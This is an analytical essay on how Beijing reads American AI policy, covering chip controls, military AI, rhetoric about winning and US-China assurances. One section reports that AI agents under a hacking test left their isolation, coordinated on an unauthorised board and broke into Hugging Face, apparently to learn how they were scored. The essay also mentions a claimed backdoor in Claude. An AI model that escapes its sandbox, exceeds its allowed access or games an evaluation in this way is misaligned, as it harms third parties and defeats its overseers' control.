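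Qi Haotian's essay on military AI comes closest to describing the fear of a disarming strike. He writes that better reconnaissance could let the stronger side find and hit the other's nuclear forces, which makes such a strike "both a possibility and a temptation". The weaker side might then feel it had to use its weapons before it lost them. Qi does not name the stronger side, but the American arsenal is much larger than China's. His remedy includes a mutual pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, which has long been China's position.

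Qi also thinks each government hopes that new technology will change things in its favour, so he rejects the version of the security dilemma in which both sides want only to keep what they have. If he is right, convincing Beijing that Americans are afraid of China would not be enough to reassure it, because the American government could be afraid and still have ambitions.

But Qi gives the United States credit for restraint. He cites a Pentagon directive that requires autonomous weapons to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that requires senior review of some of them before development and again before fielding. He also mentions an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and says that senior American officers have tried to signal restraint to avoid an arms race. So at least one Chinese expert takes American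 rules as evidence of caution. Qi still expects each side to answer the other's new deployments with equal or greater ones, because neither wants to look weak.

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, is the most hopeful of the group. He notes that both Biden and Trump kept talking to China about AI, and infers that Washington sees a need for contact whichever party is in power. He also thinks Beijing can make use of Trump's wish to look like a peacemaker. This view of Trump is the kind of judgement Yarhi-Milo found among leaders, based on a counterpart's character rather than his country's weapons.

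The essay by Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, may show the habit Jervis described of seeing a plan in other people's uncoordinated actions. Lu writes that the United States "began systematically laying the groundwork for AGI as early as 2016" and traces the effort through orders and plans from the Obama administration to Trump's second term. American readers might not recognise this history. The 2016 report it starts with, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, agreed with private experts that general AI was at least decades away. Biden and Trump disagreed about much of AI policy, and Trump's administration has formally scrapped one of Biden's main export rules. Lu is otherwise even-handed, and treats the American and Chinese approaches as rational choices by two different systems.

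Official statements are harder to interpret, because ministries respond to whatever Washington has just done. When Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies in the summer of 2026, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism" (Xiao Qian, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). After Xi's visit to the White House in September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for making AI benefit everyone, and said it rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity (Yeni Safak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Both statements, made only weeks apart, could have come from a government that feared American AI or from one that merely wanted better terms of trade.

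### How seriously do the leaders take AGI?

Evidence is mixed on whether Chinese leaders expect AGI. Lu writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. He says Americans concentrate resources on building ever better models, while China spreads AI through factories, services and government and treats general capability as a kind of infrastructure.

The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research organisation, published the opposite view. It describes AGI as a top-priority Party project that would close the gap with American firms and bring the resulting systems under Party control. Its evidence includes a Politburo session on AI that Xi led in 2018, AGI initiatives by Beijing and other local governments since 2020, and a State Council plan of August 2025 whose targets the foundation calls "AGI-linked".

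These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Lu describes the vocabulary of national strategy, while Jamestown interprets its purpose. Jamestown also says that spreading AI through the economy is one of the two pillars of Chinese policy, which is close to Lu's view. A local government can subsidise AGI research because it wants the jobs, and a target can advance general capabilities even if none of its writers believe in superintelligence. The documents show that Chinese leaders consider AI very important, but they are weak evidence that those leaders expect one country to pull suddenly and decisively ahead.

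Chinese officers have considered the possibility of AGI. In January 2025 the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, gave a full page to Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. Its English translator later found that Western analysts had hardly noticed it. A newsletter mentioned it briefly that March, and a partial translation with errors appeared a year after publication. The apparent Chinese lack of interest in AGI may therefore be partly due to Americans overlooking Chinese writing on the subject.

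Public discussion has also grown since then. Xiao Qian reports that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Z.ai, have recently spoken openly about AGI. She adds that Xi devoted one of the four parts of his July 2026 speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference to safety, and called for AI to stay under human control. But a leader who doesn't expect superintelligence could still want AI under control because he fears chatbots that criticise the Party, or accidents in power stations.

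None of these writings shows directly what the leadership believes in private. Chinese authors write under censorship and for particular audiences. The CISS essays in English are written for Americans, and their advice, such as avoiding new restrictions just before talks, would suit Beijing. PLA officers have a reason to stress foreign threats, since doing so helps them get money for their own projects. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, is closer to the leadership than a university, but outsiders see only the work it chooses to publish. Readers of published work can tell fairly well which arguments are circulating and acceptable, but they can learn little about how much weight Xi gives to any of them.

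### Chips, for sale and forbidden

The chip controls are the American action that Chinese leaders have had the longest to interpret. The Commerce Department gave military reasons when it restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022. As Kot recounts, the department said the PLA used supercomputers to improve the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, denied that the United States was seeking to decouple from China. Janet Yellen, then treasury secretary, said the controls were not meant to stifle China's modernisation.

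A Chinese official who preferred a hostile reading could support it by quoting Western experts. Kot cites Gregory Allen, who wrote that the controls would "choke off China's access to the future of AI". Another analyst thought they would openly block China's path to becoming an advanced economic peer. A chip industry expert told the New York Times that five years earlier he would have called such controls an act of war.

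Kot's history gives some support to the official explanation. From the 1990s, Washington approved exports for civilian use and refused those that would directly strengthen the PLA. As Xi tied Chinese companies more closely to the military, American officials found it harder to tell civilian buyers from military ones, and eventually they restricted the whole country. But restrictions that broad harm hospitals as well as weapons laboratories. Chinese leaders can accept that Americans began with a military worry and still conclude that Washington now tolerates, or even welcomes, the damage to civilians.

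The newest rule, which appeared on 16 November 2026, covers "remote access", or renting chips in someone else's data centre. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in Southeast Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit is equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, a tiny fraction of what a laboratory needs to train a frontier model. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and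 social media companies use.

BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, gave the modest reason that Chinese companies should not be able to get around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. This is reasonable if the original controls are justified, since a company can train the same model on rented chips as on its own.

The rule can look much worse from Beijing. BIS had previously advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its regulations, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. BIS now maintains that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly mocks. If this position surprises American export lawyers, Chinese officials have some reason to think that Washington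 makes up the rules as it goes along.

The timing made things worse. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Two months earlier, Xiao Qian had asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. A Chinese reader could easily see the friendly meeting and the new restriction as parts of the same policy.

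Domestic politics is a more likely explanation. The White House was dealing with a scandal at Nvidia over an alleged Chinese spy, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions that Congress would scrutinize the administration's handling of chip smuggling. The announcement came from the Commerce Department, but it says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this odd wording as a sign that officials disagreed over whether to issue the rule. Jervis's warning applies here, because an official in Beijing who assumes that the US government is unified will miss such a disagreement.

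Washington also still allows chip sales to China. Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese buyers could get licences for the H200, a step below Nvidia's best chip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government determined to stop Chinese AI would be unlikely to allow this. A hostile interpretation is that selling second-rate chips keeps Chinese companies dependent and one step behind while Nvidia profits. Bessent said Chinese buyers had placed few orders because China is trying to build its own chips, an effort in which he thinks it is "probably many years behind".

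Wenquan Xiao's dissertation uses a game-theoretic model to argue that states often impose sanctions when their leverage is about to disappear, rather than when it is greatest. In this account, the United States restricted chips because China was getting close to doing without them. This explanation is less benign than Washington's official one, but less alarming than talk of an act of war. It also implies that China's progress towards self-reliance can itself bring on more restrictions. But the theory fits badly with Bessent's estimate, because if China is many years behind, American leverage isn't about to disappear.

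The export controls are strong evidence that Washington wants to stay ahead in AI. They are much weaker evidence of what it would do with a decisive lead, because a frightened American government and a predatory one would both have imposed them. The H200 sales are no better evidence, since either government might have wanted Nvidia's revenue. Chinese leaders who already expect the worst will probably still see the controls as confirmation.

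### A command for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is harder to explain as trade policy. American officials justify military AI as deterrence, but a Chinese planner could reply that a country creates a separate command for something it expects to do often. If the United States and China fought, it would most likely be around Taiwan, where large numbers of autonomous drones could attack an invasion fleet. Americans would see such an attack as defending the island, but Beijing would see it as interference in a Chinese civil war.

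Qi's general concern applies to the command, although his essay does not discuss it. He fears that automated battles could move too fast for the people in charge to keep up, turning an isolated incident into a war. An American command built for that kind of fighting would give the PLA a reason to speed up its own weapons, even if neither side wanted a war.

The Shenzhen agreement on human involvement could be compatible with the new command, because a person could order an operation and leave most of what follows to machines. Bessent summarized the agreement as saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved, but neither "major" nor "involved" has an obvious meaning. A Chinese general would want to know whether the agreement covers a swarm of drones that picks its own targets after launch.

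### Losing access to American models

In June 2026 foreign nationals briefly lost access to Anthropic's models. The same month, the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. Xiao Qian describes them as treating advanced AI as a national security matter and stressing the risks of cyberattacks and harm to critical infrastructure. Anyone who accepts that reasoning can see the short suspension as a precaution. A hostile interpretation is that the suspension showed Washington can cut foreigners off from American AI whenever it likes, and that no Chinese company should build anything important on American models.

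China and the United States are each suspicious of the other's AI models. Xiao Qian reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model from internal use. American officials have considered extra security reviews for Chinese models. Each government can describe its own step as ordinary caution and the other's as hostility, which fits the pattern Jervis described.

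Beijing can learn little from a short suspension about whether the United States would ever use AI to attack China. But the suspension is evidence about whether Chinese companies could rely on sharing in the benefits of AI, which matters a great deal to a government that complains of being deprived of its right to develop. Cutting off access for even a few days may also have strengthened the position of Chinese officials who want to do without American technology.

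### When an American agent breaks in

Unlike chip rules and new commands, some American actions are unintended. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world during the test.

In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

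Xiao Qian treats the incident as a technical failure and finds it partly encouraging, because an open Chinese model from Z.ai helped contain the attack. But the victim was American. If the agents had broken into a ministry in Beijing, the attack would have looked very much like a military operation. Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of attackers working together from computers belonging to one of America's most important AI companies, which also works for the Pentagon.

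The delays would have made it look worse. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If Chinese officials had asked about such an attack on 15 July, American officials could have honestly denied any knowledge. A week later they would have had to admit that the attackers were American, and few Chinese officials would have believed that the earlier denial was sincere.

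An intruder's behavior would give Beijing some clues about whether it was a spy or an AI agent trying to raise a test score, but they would be unreliable. A spy usually wants particular secrets and tries to keep a way back in, while an agent may break into a system of no interest to any intelligence service. However, an agent may also steal passwords that a spy would want. The company's records of what it told the agents to do would be better evidence, but China would have to get them from the Americans and could not easily tell whether anything was missing.

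An early warning would probably be the most convincing sign of an accident. A government running a secret operation has little reason to tell its victim before the victim notices. Xiao Qian recommends that both governments name emergency contacts for AI incidents, and the two sides agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting them. But a warning can go out only once the company knows what its agents have done, and in July OpenAI didn't know until a week after the attack ended.

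Accidents would also become easier to fake as they became more common. Blaming an intrusion on a runaway AI agent would have sounded absurd before 2026, but it is now plausible, and an intelligence agency could use that explanation as cover for a deliberate operation. Even a genuine accident might reveal something useful about China's networks, and Beijing could not be sure that the United States would discard the information.

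Xiao Qian warns that governments might have too little time and information to tell a failure from an attack before they respond. If a file were stolen, Beijing could wait for the evidence. But if an American agent got into a power grid or a military network during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese leaders might have only hours to decide and would have to rely on what they already believed about the United States.

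## What American officials and laboratory leaders say about winning

Chinese leaders can also listen to what Americans say about AI, and Americans often talk about winning. Trump argues in his opening statement to *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), his administration's main AI strategy, that American security depends on "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". On 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told reporters at the White House that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reported for The Epoch Times. Bessent told CNBC the same day, "We must stay ahead."

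The same people also say friendly things about working with China. People tend to believe the hostile statements, and may have good reasons to, although in theory Beijing should ignore both kinds because speakers risk little by making either.

### What there is to win

Some American officials describe winning in terms of a market. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said in September 2025 that winning is about market share, according to Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda*. The Action Plan similarly argues in its opening lines, quoted by Asia Times, that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. When the plan came out, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in a White House statement (2025) that he wanted the world to keep running "on American technology".

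Others want the United States to stay ahead for its own protection. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best defence is to keep American laboratories at the frontier. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a similar position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay for the general public published on 12 September 2026, he called for slower AI development but promised that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". A Chinese lead, he wrote, "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", as quoted in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

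The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises Amodei's measures for keeping that lead, which include limits on chip sales, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes his blunter sequel of 30 November: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

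A few people have described a goal closer to dominance, and two essays from 2024 did so in most detail. One of them, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October, is mostly about curing disease and ending poverty, but it also proposes an "entente" strategy. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chains, building quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use the lead to achieve military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Its adversaries would become increasingly isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting a share of the benefits. Max Tegmark, who criticizes the strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, writes that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

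Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. It might even allow the leading country to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. He wanted the United States and its allies to have that lead, partly because it would give them time to make the technology safe.

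Chinese readers therefore have grounds to believe that influential Americans want a decisive strategic advantage. Both writers wanted it for purposes they considered good, and neither spoke for the government. But Amodei now runs one of the two or three most important AI companies in the world, and the Action Plan uses some of the same terms he does.

### Which of these goals are zero-sum?

In a zero-sum contest, whatever one side gains, the other loses. Market share is zero-sum because the shares always add up to 100 percent. But the market is growing, so Chinese companies could lose share and still earn more every year. Losing share would still be a problem for Beijing because customers come to depend on their suppliers. Mark MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, writes that export controls turned out to give Washington a "kill switch" over American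 models abroad. If the world ran on American technology, Washington would have that power over many countries.

Only one country can be ahead, but being second need not be a disaster. The Action Plan's comparison of AI to the space race is less threatening than it sounds, because the Soviet Union lost that race but kept its territory and most of its security.

A defensive lead becomes a problem when nobody says how large it has to be. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks Amodei which capabilities the United States should lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. If Americans would feel safe only with a lead so large that China couldn't resist them, the two countries can't both be safe, even if every American involved considers the policy defensive. A lead just large enough for Americans to fix software flaws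 before Chinese hackers can exploit them would threaten China much less.

Trump's goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance is zero-sum if he means it literally, because China would have to be unable to challenge the United States. The entente is zero-sum in power but not in wealth, since China would get richer if it accepted defeat. But the Communist Party puts its own political security first, so by its own priorities it would lose more than it gained.

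It is hard to know what Trump meant by "Whoever wins SI wins," which sounds like the most zero-sum statement of all, because he did not say what the winner would get. According to Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, he had used almost the same words in September when he rejected a slowdown. In that setting he was arguing against regulating American companies, and the phrase does not commit him to doing anything to China.

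### What the same people say about cooperation

At the same press conference, within minutes of saying "whoever wins SI wins", Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He explained that the technology "may be too super" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

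This was a quick change of position. On 14 September Trump had called efforts to make his administration slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Ten days later, before Xi's visit to Washington, he said that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). VOA quotes him in Shenzhen as both opposing "any form of globalist regulation" and saying that "we have to be careful". Chinese officials trying to work out his policy could find quotations that support conflicting conclusions.

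Bessent was more consistent. When CNBC asked how Washington could race China and also agree with it on human control of military decisions, he said these were separate matters. The distinction makes sense, because two countries can compete to build better missiles while both wanting to avoid firing one by mistake. But Beijing cannot learn from an agreement on accidents what the United States would do with a large lead.

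Amodei's plan ends with global coordination, and he accepts that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". But he wants to keep the American lead in the meantime, and in the same sentence he calls China autocratic. Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the spread of the technology.

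These offers are probably sincere, and a Chinese government that had already lost the AI race might welcome them, but they are less attractive before then. Aschenbrenner's deal would begin just when China could no longer hold the United States to it. Amodei's version is better for China because talks could start while the two countries' AI capabilities were still close, but he would still use the chip restrictions to stop China from narrowing the gap.

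### Beijing's replies

Chinese officials and state media responded to Amodei's September essay within two days. On Sunday the state-run *Global Times* published an editorial calling it a "Cold War playbook" for AI, "packed with containment provisions targeting China". A senior security official then published his own essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. On Monday, when a reporter asked about Amodei's essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

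A few days earlier, American agencies had also accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's Commerce Ministry replied that many companies use distillation and that the United States wants a "monopoly of the AI industry".

Beijing made a similar complaint earlier, after Vice President JD Vance warned other countries in February 2025 against working on AI with authoritarian regimes. The foreign ministry answered that it opposed drawing lines by ideology and stretching the idea of national security, according to *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu* in the Slovak magazine Trend.

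All of these replies are about China being held back or shut out. None includes the charge that the United States plans to use AI to disarm China or overthrow the Party, although Amodei had once written openly about military superiority. Chinese officials may worry mainly about development. But they also want support from other countries, many of which resent American control of technology and have no stake in China's nuclear deterrent. A complaint about monopoly appeals to those countries more than one about a first strike, so officials have reason to complain about monopoly even if the leadership privately fears a first strike.

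Readers can easily mistake commentary for a government's position. Alberto's article attributes the "Cold War playbook" remark to Xi, but it came from a newspaper editorial. Chinese readers could likewise treat Amodei's essay as American policy, even though the president rejected calls for a slowdown two days after it appeared.

### Why believe hostile talk?

A statement is informative if hostile and friendly governments differ in how likely they are to make it. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Washington would abuse a decisive lead. He thinks a government that would abuse it is 90 percent likely to talk about dominance, and one that would not is 60 percent likely to. Hearing such talk should raise his estimate from 50 to 60 percent. He also thinks a government that would abuse its lead is 80 percent likely to say friendly things about cooperation, and one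 that would not is 90 percent likely to. Hearing friendly talk should lower his estimate only from 50 to 47 percent.

The figures are invented, but the reasoning behind them is ordinary. Threatening statements are better evidence of a government's intentions than friendly ones, because a government that means harm has a strong reason to sound friendly, while one that means no harm usually has little reason to sound threatening.

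This argument fails if peaceful governments also gain from threatening talk. If the analyst decides that American politicians will boast about dominance almost regardless of what they intend, he might raise his estimate of the chance that a peaceful government would talk this way from 60 percent to 85. The same speech would then raise his estimate of the chance that American intentions are hostile from 50 percent to 51. So how much Beijing should infer from hostile American talk depends largely on why Americans talk that way.

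American officials and laboratory leaders have plenty of motives besides hostility to China for talking about winning. David Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei wrote his September essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. A company benefits if investors believe that its product will decide the balance of power. Amodei acknowledges in the essay that critics accuse him of hype and of seeking rules that favour his own firm. The Chinese threat is also a convenient argument against regulation, and Trump has used it that way.

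Anthropic's behaviour also suggests that its leaders care about more than the race. In November the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial", because American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The country as a whole gave up much less, because other American companies kept going. Still, someone who cared only about beating China would not have chosen the delay.

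#### Talk that matches policy

Talk is more believable when the speaker's actions match it. MacCarthy connects the Action Plan's language of dominance with what he calls a licensing regime for American models, in which officials use export controls to decide who may have which model. Chip controls also fit that language, as does Anthropic's conduct. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the Senate, said it had stopped serving firms anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China.

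Friendly talk has a worse record. Sinocism's *US "seriously distorts and exaggerates China's measures"?* reports that He Yongqian, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokeswoman, complained in October 2025 that Washington had introduced 20 measures against China in just over 20 days after trade talks in Madrid. She was defending China's new export controls on rare earths at the time, so she had reason to inflate the count. Even so, anyone who repeatedly saw hostile regulations follow friendly meetings would learn to discount the meetings.

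If the talk of dominance is credible only because of policy, though, it may add very little. Beijing would know about the chip controls even if no American had ever mentioned dominance. The talk matters mainly when the motive for a policy is ambiguous, as it is with the chip controls. A president who says he wants unchallenged dominance makes a predatory motive for the controls look somewhat more likely.

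#### Talk meant for other Americans

Many of the competitive statements were addressed to Americans, and people often assume that politicians are more honest at home. Chhabra asked senators to "maintain and extend America's lead". In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, January 2025), Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, urged the incoming administration to establish a "historic advantage" for the free world.

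People who ask for chip controls presumably want them, so their requests are useful evidence. But speakers also have the strongest reasons to exaggerate to home audiences, who provide votes, contracts and investment. Chhabra criticised the Biden administration for moving too slowly, a popular criticism in Washington in 2025. Many of the friendly statements were also made to home audiences, so if domestic talk is candid, Beijing should believe them as well as the competitive ones. Trump announced the guardrails to the White House press corps, and Bessent described both the race and the agreement on human control in one interview.

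A private remark that harmed the speaker's standing at home would be much better evidence than public statements. Chinese intelligence may have such remarks, but none have been published.

#### The cost of being wrong

If a Chinese leader mistakes a hostile United States for a friendly one, the Party could lose its hold on power. The opposite mistake wastes money and worsens relations. If the first mistake is 20 times as bad as the second, the leader should take precautions whenever he thinks the chance of hostility is above about 5 percent.

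This explains Chinese leaders' cautious behaviour better than it explains their beliefs. Beijing could harden its missile forces and subsidise its own chips as a precaution, while thinking that most American talk of dominance is bluster. An outsider who saw only these measures might wrongly conclude that Beijing believed all the talk.

Assuming the worst can also be dangerous for Chinese leaders. Bombing American data centres because of a mistaken fear could start a nuclear war, which would be at least as bad for the Party as a hostile American lead. The risk of wrongly trusting the United States is therefore a reason for China to prepare its defences and develop AI faster, but not generally a reason to attack.

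#### How much Beijing discounts

Chinese officials should be able to recognise when Americans are saying things for effect, because they have experience of doing so themselves. In September 2025, just before a call between Xi and Trump, Chinese firms and regulators made a series of announcements about how little they needed Nvidia's chips. Transformer judged these announcements mostly marketing and propaganda.

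The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China's strategy shows little belief in superintelligence. It describes a Chinese plan to follow one or two years behind American models, spend about ten years catching up on chips, and win by putting AI into factories, drones and robots. A government that expected a sudden, permanent American victory would hardly accept that gap. But China's access to advanced chips is limited, so the plan may reflect what is possible more than what its leaders believe.

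Some Chinese commentators think the Americans mean what they say but are wrong about the technology. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di compares the American pursuit of AI to a quest for divine enlightenment and expects the bubble to burst. He also wants China to compete by using subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI. A reader who shares his view can believe that Washington wants dominance without being alarmed, but could quickly become alarmed if American systems began to do what their makers promised.

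Hostile talk deserves more weight than friendly talk, but only modestly more. American speakers have so many reasons to exaggerate that the word "dominance" doesn't prove much. It does the most damage among Chinese officials who already distrust the United States, because they can quote it.

### Would softer language help?

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the commentator Zvi supports export controls but thinks aggressively adversarial talk about China does not help. If he is right, Americans could keep the controls and drop some of that talk without losing much.

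American officials might gain little by dropping the word "dominance". China tried something similar in 2018, when it largely stopped using the name *Made in China 2025* in public after American complaints about the industrial plan. Many American officials concluded that the programme had continued without the label. Chinese officials who remember this would probably draw the same conclusion if Washington changed its language but kept every restriction in place.

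The 2025 plan says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will gain "economic and military benefits". The government's website for the plan, the White House's *AI Action Plan*, has almost the same sentence but with "security" in place of "military", and it also promises "human flourishing". The difference may only reflect an editor's preference, but both versions are public, and a suspicious reader who compared them would see an attempt to hide the military purpose.

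American officials and laboratory leaders also can't easily give one message at home and another abroad. Amodei needs to persuade Americans that slowing down won't let China win, so he promises to keep the lead. He would probably lose support in Washington without that promise, but it allowed the *Global Times* to present a proposal for safer AI as a plan for containing China.

More precise language would probably help more than softer language. An official could say that the United States wants its companies to have the most customers, or wants to find software flaws before attackers do, and that it does not need China to be defenceless. Such a statement would not bind the United States, but Chinese analysts could compare it with later budgets, deployments and export rules. They cannot check a stated goal of "dominance" in this way, because almost any American use of AI is compatible with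 it.

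## Official assurances since 2024, and whom they bind

In talks between May 2024 and November 2026, American and Chinese officials also exchanged several assurances about AI. An assurance given to a foreign government could be worth more than a slogan meant for voters. How much more depends on whether it is in writing, whether China could see a breach, and whether the United States would face consequences for one.

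### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, credits the meeting with making AI a standing item in official talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, an article for Brookings, are less positive. The Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House, who later joined Anthropic, and Seth Center of the State Department. The Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Each side learned that the other was willing to talk, but they issued no joint statement and neither promised anything. American officials said afterwards they had raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials said they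 had objected to American restrictions.

The first real assurance came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting. Human control was already American policy under the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear forces. MacCarthy and Schonander think each government had its own reasons for the policy, and that the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it.

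The Lima statement is easy to believe because no president wants a machine to start a nuclear war. But Beijing can learn little from it about American intentions, because a United States that was planning a disarming strike on China would also want a human to order the strike.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

The official talks then lapsed for more than two years. The next session, in September 2026, was the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

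At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI. Bessent told CNBC during the summit that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Five days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, confirmed a looser agreement to hold a dialogue and spoke of developing and governing AI for the common good, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent's protocol was about terrorists and criminals, whom both governments fear, and contained no promise about what the United States would do with its own systems.

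Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, alongside trade talks and a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The Chinese side called it "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Diplomats often use "candid" when they have disagreed. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that someone involved on the Chinese side said time had been very short and the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November.

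After the summit, each government published its own text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they are so similar that officials probably agreed on most of the wording in advance. Both announce a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue and would meet again "by November 2026", while the Chinese government wrote that the two countries had agreed to establish it and would meet "in November 2026".

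The two governments also used different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The name itself matters little, but the difference shows that the two governments' accounts of the agreement don't match, and there are few chances to check one against the other.

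The two texts share more serious gaps. Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents are grave enough for the channel or what a notification would contain. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), officials also haven't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian argues that the channel can't remain a verbal agreement. It wants the governments to settle which events they must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens to a government that fails to report.

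### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen understanding

Bessent gave the fullest American statement so far in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November, and the Treasury published the text. He declared "firmly and unequivocally" that the United States wants "to de-risk, not to decouple", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also said the AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

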